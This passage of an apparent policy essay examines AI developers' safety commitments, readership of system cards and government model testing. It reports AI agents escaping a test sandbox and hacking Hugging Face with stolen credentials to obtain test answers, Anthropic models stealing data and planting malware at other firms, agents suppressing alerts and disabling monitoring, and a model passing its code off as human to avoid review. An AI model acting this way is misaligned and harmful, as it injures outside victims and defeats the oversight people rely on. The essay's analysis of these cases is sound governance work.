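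OpenAI interpreted its promise to mean that it complied as long as the model lacked long-range autonomy. But it also wrote that it had no robust way to measure that ability and was relying on proxies, such as a public test of how well models carry out command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that these proxies showed no long-range autonomy and that experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found none.

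OpenAI seems to have handled two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out. It was also unsure whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, but accepted the absence of evidence for such autonomy as sufficient. If OpenAI had applied the cautious rule to both, the safeguards would have been necessary even on its own reading.

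The Midas Project made its allegation within five days of the release. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. Most of these people were already critics of AI companies, but their argument rests on published text that anyone can check.

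OpenAI could probably have avoided most of this by amending its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar point when he called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But the critics had a case partly because OpenAI was candid in the card about its monitoring and its lack of good autonomy tests, and a company that disclosed less would have been harder to accuse.

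CAISI and AISI both had early access to the model. OpenAI says CAISI tested the model's hacking ability and AISI tried to get past the filters on users' requests. Neither seems to have examined the safeguards on internal use, so government testing probably did not help settle the dispute.

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme, but the investigation he discussed concerned sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed by early December, though a confidential inquiry is possible. So far the dispute has brought OpenAI some bad press and led it to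 promise to write more clearly. Even SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be tiny for a company that Gallagher says investors value at 730 billion dollars.

More precise wording might not have prevented an argument. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The number left no room for dispute, so the argument was over which models the limit covered.

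### Anthropic drops its pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its 2023 pledge to pause if its protections were not ready. The company disclosed the change itself by publishing the new policy, and its staff defended the decision. However, Zhu's counts suggest that the company's account left out many of the smaller changes.

Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic on the reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." The people who interpreted a borderline test knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while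 competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is plausible, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may be an example of the same pressure at another company. But it is at least as good an argument for letting an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold as it is for dropping the pause, since an outside body would not lose money by saying yes.

Kaplan's argument depends on what a pause would achieve. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model two months later, with weaker safeguards, a pause by Anthropic might do very little for the public and lose the company its influence. A pause would do more good if the main danger came from Anthropic's own model, or if other companies and governments took it as a reason to act. The old pledge committed Anthropic to stopping in all of these situations.

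In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate the cost. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that a promise binding only one company is unstable, and concludes that the law should bind all companies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade in its index, but in the same index asked the company to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

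Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher's sharpest criticism is that this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On this reading, California can enforce only the vague framework, not Anthropic's detailed policy, which is voluntary. If that is right, the company could drop the pause without changing the framework, and an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find nothing wrong.

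On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

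Accelerationists are unlikely to have signed because they regretted the loss of a promise to pause, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people objected to that change. Tegmark also chairs the Future of Life Institute, so the two public rebukes are not entirely independent. The timing may have mattered more than the number of signatures, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors can put financial pressure on the company that researchers can't. It is too early to say whether the statement affected the price of the shares or anything else.

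### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

The fourth case began with an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased model and others on one that was already public.

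OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, which is a broader promise than a clause in a framework. California says OpenAI also broke its own internal policies.

Accounts conflict over who noticed the break-in first. The state says OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that Hugging Face's security team spotted suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it noticed too. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the break-in, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping it secret.

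Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by searching its own records, although no regulator had ordered it to. According to Freedman and Hadfield, it found three earlier break-ins at other firms. Its models had carried them out because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models had stolen data in one break-in and planted malware in another. Anthropic had not detected the break-ins at the time, and might never have looked for them if OpenAI had said nothing.

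Governments then moved quite fast:

- **August.** A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- **September.** Politico reported that Bonta had opened an investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with him in 2025, when it restructured. It required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.
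- **End of September.** Bonta served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports of a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.
- **16 November.** California sued OpenAI, just under four months after the announcement.

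The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The court has not yet decided the case.

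The incident had already cost OpenAI money and time before the lawsuit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to its new security measures. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against the original bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells systems for controlling AI, said the extra rules might be necessary but might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for compliance.

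California says that during its investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The number doesn't show how serious most of these episodes were, but it makes the Hugging Face attack much harder to treat as a freak event. The state's powers also had limits. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents".

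Publication helped bring about government action in this case, though Hugging Face could have raised the alarm itself. The GPT-5.3-Codex case involved the same company, attorney general and year, but it was a dispute about the wording of a framework and led to no visible action. The break-in had a named victim and led to a lawsuit. Two cases can't establish a rule, but this difference is roughly what the theory of fire alarms would predict, since an injured party has both a reason to complain and evidence that an official can understand.

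The lawsuit may also discourage other companies from publishing, because Bonta used OpenAI's own reports against it. In one from October, the company said that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at another developer might read the complaint and recommend saying less. California could reduce that risk by penalizing companies less if they disclose problems promptly and more if they conceal them.

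### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When no document or victim reveals a breach, the evidence has to come from employees or from outside evaluators whom the company lets in. A dispute in October 2026 involved both groups. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

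OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

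Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules were. OpenAI does have secrets it needs to protect, such as details that would help someone steal a model. But whichever account is right, other employees who aren't sure exactly what they can share will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may not realise that anything is missing. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers who go to officials would not obviously cover a conversation with METR.

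### What the table leaves out

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic's pause | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | A safety report with each major release | Safeguards for models at the High cyber level | A pause if protections were not ready | Strict control and constant oversight of tests |
| What exposed the gap | The absence of a card | A note in the system card | The new policy itself | OpenAI's announcement, after Hugging Face noticed the attack |
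| Who objected, and when | Journalists, within about a week; politicians after five months | The Midas Project, within five days | Critics of the new policy; a mass statement after nine months | 15 states, the following month |
| The company's answer | The report was coming; it had not reneged | The wording was ambiguous; it had complied | A lone pause makes no sense while rivals continue | Every lab has this problem; it had been open about it |
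| Known cost | Bad press | Bad press | Bad press, shortly before a share sale | Research delays, a lawsuit and possible penalties |

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies break promises, or which kinds they break, because a breach appears in the table only if it left public evidence. Suppose companies committed 20 breaches in a year, five in their paperwork and 15 in how they tested or used models internally. If outsiders noticed four of the paperwork breaches and one of the internal ones, paperwork would make up 80% of known breaches but only 25% of all breaches.

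Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman has an interest in making this argument, since his organisation promotes independent verifiers. The claim is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had detected. It fits Anthropic's break-ins much better, since even Anthropic didn't know about them for months.

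The choice of companies is also skewed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. They appear here partly because they are large and famous, which attracts scrutiny, and partly because they publish enough for someone to find a contradiction. The absence of DeepSeek and Mistral is not evidence that they behave better.

Officials could get a fairer estimate than allegations provide by choosing releases at random and examining the internal records of each one, including those that nobody had complained about. Collecting more allegations would not correct the bias, because they would all have been selected in the same way.

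## How many people read safety reports, and what keeps readers away

OpenAI's critics were able to object to one sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex because somebody had read its system card to the end. It is unclear how many people read that far, since developers don't appear to publish view or download counts for their system cards and no independent count seems to be available. The nearest evidence comes from other long documents that companies publish for the public's benefit, and from interviews with people who work on AI testing.

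### The few figures on AI documents

It is easier to find out how long the cards are than how many people read them. In an exercise for software testers, Workroom Productions notes that Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessment, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had more than 200. The blog kingjinsight gives 232 pages for the Claude Opus 4.7 card of the same month. In June 2026 Anthropic published a single card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) puts that card at 319 pages. Reading it all would take more than six hours, assuming 300 words a page and 250 words a minute.

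Most model cards are much shorter. On Hugging Face, the median card has about 238 words, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers more than a million cards.

Researchers have used Hugging Face's counts of model downloads to look for signs that the cards matter. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate correlation with higher weekly downloads. But a card also explains how to run a model, which may be all that most users want from it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues counted words related to safety and governance in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in those word counts. So users may prefer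 a model with a card, but there is little sign that they prefer one whose card contains more about safety.

Even if developers published page views, the figures would be hard to interpret because many visitors are now machines. GitBook, which hosts documentation for software companies, reports that AI tools made up about 9% of page views on its sites in January 2025 and 41% in December. A system card with 100,000 views might have had far fewer human readers, though some of the automated views would have been on a person's behalf.

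### Annual reports, software licences and privacy policies

Public companies in the United States must file a long annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts it online. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counted requests for these reports in the commission's server logs from 2003 to 2012. The average company with publicly traded shares had 28.4 requests from investors on the day of filing and the day after. The median company had only nine requests on the day it filed, according to a passage quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2018).

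These counts somewhat understate readership. Investors can get a report from the company's website or from a data service, and one analyst may read it for thousands of clients. A frontier developer's system card also probably gets far more attention than a typical company's report, since there are thousands of public companies and only a few frontier developers. But investors have money at stake, and most potential readers of a system card don't.

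Even investors with money at stake overlook changes in company reports. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018) describes a study by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, who compared the wording of companies' successive reports over two decades. They calculated the returns from buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot. This strategy would have earned 4% to 7% a year more than expected, and over 22% when based on changes to the section on risks. If investors had noticed the new wording when it appeared, share prices would have moved at once and left little profit to make. Instead, prices took up to 18 months to reflect the information. They adjusted faster when more investors downloaded the old and new reports together.

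Prices did eventually reflect the information, but a delay like that is more serious for AI because a developer may replace a model within months.

Software licences have a much less professional audience. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Because opening a licence takes one click, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it. In a related study of shoppers' clicks, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying the licence more prominently barely changed how many people read it.

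Someone buying a cheap program has little reason to study its licence, but a bank choosing an AI model may have a team to check it. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary chatbot users but a poor one to large customers, who may ask the developer for information privately.

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website they visit in a year. It used the lengths of policies on 75 popular websites and an estimate of how many sites an American visits annually. Reading each site's policy once, at 250 words a minute, would take more than 200 hours a year. The paper did not measure how many people read the policies. Its total also comes from many short documents, whereas someone interested in frontier AI faces a few very long ones. A specialist could read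 every major system card, but it would take up a noticeable part of the working year.

### Why a willing reader gives up

Length affects even the most committed readers. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that cards now come out so often that he concentrates on what has changed. His review is about 4,500 words long and covers a card of more than 200 pages. This is a sensible way to save time, but if a company repeats a weak test in five consecutive cards, a reader who concentrates on changes could miss it in every card after the first.

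Mistakes are also harder to spot in a long document. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "low" in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card but "very low" in the detailed assessment. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after release, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). The changelog doesn't record whether a reader or an employee found the discrepancy.

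The technical language also excludes many people. The headings in Anthropic's card include "AAV capsid packaging prediction", a biology test involving the protein shell of a virus, and "Inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness", which means suppressing the patterns inside a model that show it has recognised a test. Few people know enough about both virology and machine learning to judge both sections.

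Policymakers seem to struggle most with safety reports. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards* and concluded that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers, who lack time and technical knowledge and often read the reports "at a high level". That conclusion rests on two of the ten interviewees, a policy researcher and someone who helps deliver evaluations and develop standards, so it is partly secondhand.

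Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, got similar answers when they interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists between February and April 2026. All the policy interviewees said that people in their field need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical results. The paper gives the number of interviewees as 12 in one place and 10 in another. Both studies are small, and Anka Reuel worked on both, but the complaint is specific and plausible for anyone who has to read a 319-page document.

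Readers who finish one card then find it hard to compare with the next. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes how differently five developers document their models. xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack for Grok 4.1, while Google included sections on training data and environmental impact for Gemini 3. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave the most space to safety tests.

A model's score on a test depends on how someone runs it, so using the same test doesn't solve this problem. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations had reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Readers can seldom compare a developer's result with an outsider's, because 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 combinations of a model and a test in their database had results from only one of the two. For 180 combinations that both had reported, Reuel and colleagues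 checked whether each party had published basic settings, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. The developers had published none of them, and the outsiders about 17%.

Anthropic discloses in its Fable 5 card that its figures for rival models generally come from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. This practice is reasonable, but a table of several companies' models may compare results from different testing methods.

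Developers leave out some detail on purpose. The Fable 5 card does not reveal how the safeguard meant to stop people from copying a model by training another on its answers works. Osmani, a software engineer, reports that publishing the mechanism could help attackers and accepts this as a fair reason. Some other omissions are harder to defend. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers and found that only seven stated what access, computing power or time the testers had. Only three covered matters such as how the testers were chosen or their conflicts of interest. Knowing that a team had four days, for example, would help readers a great deal in deciding how much to trust a reassuring result, and publishing it would rarely help anyone do harm.

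Timing is another obstacle. Anthropic dated the Fable 5 card 9 June, the day it released the model, and OpenAI also published its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on release day. California's SB 53 doesn't require them to publish earlier. An outsider who finds a serious flaw after a week of reading can only ask the company to fix or withdraw a product that people are already using. The document may also change after most reviewers have finished. OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the Astra card on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, and an appendix on a new product a week later. The card's changelog lists both additions, but readers would have to go back and check it.

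Most people make no decisions that depend on the card. Goldman reports that when Fable 5 came out, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, wrote that it outperformed nearly every other public model he had used, and did not focus on its restrictions. Most customers probably also choose a model mainly for its performance. A legislator or a worried member of the public may care more about the safety tests, but neither decides whether the model is released. People tend not to use information that arrives when they have no choice to make, as with the hospital reports in Fung and colleagues' action cycle.

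Finally, a careful review benefits everyone, but the reviewer bears the cost. Suppose a review takes 40 hours of an expert's time, worth $4,000, and is worth five cents to each of a million users. The total benefit is $50,000, far more than the cost. But no user would pay $4,000 for a benefit of five cents, and the expert can't easily charge people who can read the conclusions free on social media. Existing reviews come from enthusiasts, campaigners, academics and journalists, who focus on the parts that interest them.

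### Whether a few readers are enough

Low readership would matter less if a few attentive readers could protect everyone else. Economists call this the informed-minority argument. If enough customers read the terms and refuse to buy when the terms are bad, a seller who can't tell who has read them has to offer everyone good terms. Bakos and colleagues describe this as a common reason for leaving contracts unregulated.

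The share of customers who must read a contract to deter an unfair term depends on how much the seller would gain from the term. Suppose a seller makes a profit of *m* on each customer and could make an extra *g* on each by adding an unfair term, but a share *s* of customers would read the term and leave. Per original customer, the seller would earn (1 − *s*)(*m* + *g*) with the term and *m* without it. The term reduces the seller's profit only if *s* is greater than *g* ÷ (*m* + *g*).

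If a seller makes $20 per customer and the unfair term adds $1, about 4.8% of customers (1 ÷ 21) would have to read the term and leave to make it unprofitable. Bakos and colleagues found that 0.1% to 0.2% opened the licence. Even if all of them left, a 0.2% loss of customers would deter only terms worth less than about four cents per customer.

People who read an unfavourable safety report might still keep using the product. Marotta-Wurgler found that the few shoppers who read a product's licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was.

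A few of an AI developer's customers spend enormous amounts, which isn't true of software shoppers. The pressure on the developer depends on the share of revenue it would lose, so one government department that reads the safety report could matter more than 100,000 individuals who don't. But the argument that a few readers can hold a developer to its promises also depends on those readers protecting themselves, and customers who avoid a dangerous model mostly do so for other reasons.

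The Fable 5 card gives the best evidence that a few readers can sometimes be enough. In a paragraph of the original version, Anthropic disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker help to people developing frontier language models. Other safeguards in Fable 5 openly passed requests to a less capable model, but these limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the passage and credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting it.

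Goldman reports that researchers, developers and policy experts protested on social media within hours of the release on 9 June. They included open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and safety experts who usually agree with it. By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologised. On 11 June it updated the card to describe the new version, in which Fable 5 passes such requests to an older model.

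One paragraph in 319 pages led to a change in about a day, but almost everything about this case favoured the readers. The paragraph was in plain English, and it affected the people most likely to read a system card, who were also paying customers. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale just over a week earlier. The change was also fairly modest, since Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place.

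The same card contained another admission that was arguably more important for the public. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Although this was in the executive summary, none of the critics Goldman quotes mentioned it. They were responding to something else, and biosecurity specialists may well have discussed the weapons judgment elsewhere, but no comparable group of customers had a personal reason to be angry about it.

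The case also shows that an informed minority may want something different from everyone else. Anthropic said it imposed the hidden limits because other developers might use its model to build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. If that was right, the critics may have made a safety measure easier to get around. If Anthropic was mainly holding back its competitors, as some of the critics argued, the public gained from the change. Either way, the AI researchers who forced the change were defending their own access, and no one had asked them to represent the general public.

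### How disclosure affects the writer

Publication may change a company's behaviour even when hardly anyone reads the result. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman reviewed research on compulsory disclosure and concluded that it often has little effect on the people who receive the information and a substantial effect on those who provide it. They suggested that providers overestimate how closely the public is watching, and called this the "telltale heart" effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who imagines that others can hear his victim's heart beating.

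A system card could work in the same way. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes examples of the model doing worse than a human researcher would. In one, the model tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. Someone at the company had to collect these examples, decide which to publish and prepare to explain them. That work could lead the company to fix a problem even if no outsider read the card. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because only the company can see what its staff would have done without the card.

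Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman also found that disclosure sometimes makes providers behave worse. In experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, perhaps because they felt their audience had been warned. A developer that has admitted a weakness on page 200 of a report might similarly feel entitled to release the model anyway. Reuel and colleagues worry that a company could present thorough documentation as proof of good testing, even though poor testing can also be thoroughly documented.

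The effect on writers is therefore a reason to keep requiring publication, but a weak reason to rely on it. The effect also depends on writers fearing readers' objections, and that fear may fade if companies publish dozens of cards and almost nobody objects.

### Organised review and AI readers

One remedy is to pay a small group to read safety reports on everyone's behalf. Its members would check whether each report's conclusions follow from its evidence and look for other explanations of the results. They would ask the people who designed each test whether the company had used it properly, and press the company for evidence that it cites but doesn't publish. They would publish a short verdict in plain language.

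Reviewing major system cards would not need many people. If frontier developers publish 40 a year and each takes two specialists two weeks to review, the work comes to 160 person-weeks, or between three and four full-time staff. Covering the different subjects might take ten specialists, but hiring them would still be a much smaller task than persuading the public to read system cards.

A permanent group could also keep a list of weaknesses and check whether they reappear, which would make up for reviewers looking only at changes. It is harder to decide who pays for the group and how to avoid putting candid companies at a disadvantage, as scoring can. Reviewers who criticise one developer for a mistake should also name the competitors that haven't disclosed whether they made the same one.

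AI models can reduce the work of getting through the documents. Mowshowitz advises readers who find something confusing in his review to ask one of three AI models, Fable, Opus or Sol. The silent revision study used Claude models to compare hundreds of commitments across versions of safety frameworks, a job that few people would do by hand. *AI Transparency Atlas* presents a system that scores model cards automatically. Across 100 cards, technical subjects appeared in more than 90%, while safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half.

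Software is good at finding a missing section, a changed sentence or two figures that don't match. It could probably have caught the conflict between "low" and "very low" on the first day. It would work better if companies published their results in a standard format. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that most cards are PDFs or web pages and that very few provide structured data that other programs can use.

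Neither an AI model nor a person can tell from a card that the company ran an easier test than it should have or left out an embarrassing result. Using a company's model to assess that company also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's card, for example, has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own alignment. Such a review may catch errors, but an outsider would want a second opinion from a competitor's model and preferably from a human.

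Reuel and colleagues built a tool that shows the same test results in two ways, with technical settings for researchers and plain-language warnings for policymakers. One interviewee called the time it saved "huge". This is encouraging, but the interviewees were speaking to the tool's makers, who still plan to study systematically how well it works. Even with a perfect summary, a busy official still has to work out how to respond to the results.

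### Risk reports and who would judge them

Some of the trouble may come from the kind of document that companies write. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety organisation argues that companies should instead publish a risk report, which collects the important evidence on both sides. It would cover:

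- whether the company followed its own commitments, and how well they worked;
- security incidents, cases of misbehaviour by models, and mistakes that could become dangerous later;
- interviews with employees about current and future risks;
- risks that the company doesn't have enough evidence to rule out.

A risk report would need to contain enough for an informed reader to judge how dangerous the company's models are, but it wouldn't need to end with a verdict of its own.

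Redwood's main worry about safety cases is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will start thinking like advocates, especially if the company would release the model even without a convincing argument. Redwood also considers companies' current safety policies so weak and vague that checking whether a company complied reveals little about the danger.

Redwood itself raises a serious objection to risk reports. A developer should have to prove that its model is safe, and a risk report seems to remove that burden. Evidence will often be scarce, partly because companies can avoid looking for it. Under a safety case, scarce evidence means the company can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. In a risk report, the same lack of evidence may come across as "no compelling evidence of danger" and sound like permission to continue.

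Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and carry on. It doubts that complaints about a badly argued safety case would make anyone act. It would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it, and wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. A commenter on the essay doubts that the document's name would change what researchers are willing to write about extreme dangers. That seems fair if the same managers approve the text either way, so it matters a lot who else sees the evidence.

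Redwood would give that job to publicly named outside experts with no financial ties to AI companies. They would see the full report, ask for more information, and publish their own comments on the level of risk. The company could black out sensitive material under a published policy, and the reviewers would state whether the redactions hid anything important. Ideally, a team of outsiders would also write the report, working inside the company with the same access as employees.

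Redwood doesn't think outsiders would always judge better than a company's own staff, at least at companies with relatively strong safety teams. However, the public can see which outside group a company has refused to admit, but may never learn who sits on an internal team. Several groups could review the same report to avoid relying on one group's opinions. Redwood suggests selecting them by criteria such as a large deposit, a number of signatures or a government appointment. Reviewers might also have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. That would make them more independent but shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for these companies or hope to.

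The arrangement could also make companies more secretive internally. Redwood expects staff would trust embedded outsiders less than colleagues, and might avoid sharing bad news that could end up in the report. It admits the full version would be expensive and complicated. It is open to delaying that version until AI can substantially speed up AI research, for instance by making algorithms improve one and a half times as fast, but wants companies to start practising well before then.

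Anthropic already publishes risk reports that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can send for outside review, but this still falls short of Redwood's proposal because the company writes the reports itself. If a company adopted the whole plan, the number of people who read the full report would matter much less, because a few named experts would have read the unredacted version and everyone else could read the experts' comments, which might fit on two pages.

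## The record of government testing of AI models

Officials can see things that a system card leaves out, at least when a company gives them access. Two government institutes have tested unreleased models since 2024, almost always by agreement with the developer. Since June 2026 the US government has also held back some releases, although no law requires companies to get its approval.

### What officials see in a test

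A developer that has an agreement with AISI or CAISI typically gives officials access to a late version of a model days or weeks before release. Officials usually send requests to the model on the company's computers and do not hold its weights. The developer may also supply a variant that rarely refuses requests. Officials give the model sets of questions and practical exercises, such as breaking into a simulated network, and try to get around its safeguards. The developer normally gets the results before the release, but neither institute can delay it. Other agencies may also get the results, while the public learns only what the institute or the company decides to publish.

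The time allowed for testing matters because some faults are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts at a task. Officials who have time for 500 attempts have about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^500). With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A clean result from a short test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe. The two institutes warned in their joint reports of 2024 that they had worked with limited time and resources.

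These tests measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Checking whether a company kept its promise mostly requires other evidence, such as when the company ran its own tests, which version it tested, who decided that a result fell below a threshold, and what employees could do with the model before release. This is probably why CAISI and AISI couldn't settle the later dispute even though they had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

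How dangerous a model is does not show whether the company kept its promises, because a company can fully keep a weak promise and release a very dangerous model, or skip every test it promised and release a harmless one. Testing a model's abilities therefore helps to enforce a promise mainly when the promise depends on a threshold. An official result above the threshold would then contradict a company that claimed its model was below it. But officials would have to use the company's own definition, such as OpenAI's "novice" who gets meaningful help, and report the result to somebody who could act on it.

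### How the two institutes got access

The UK set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading companies agreed that governments could help test their models. The agreement was vague about when and how. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not let the institute test a model before its release.

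Access improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic let Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. In August, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered models before and after release. The two institutes published joint reports on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

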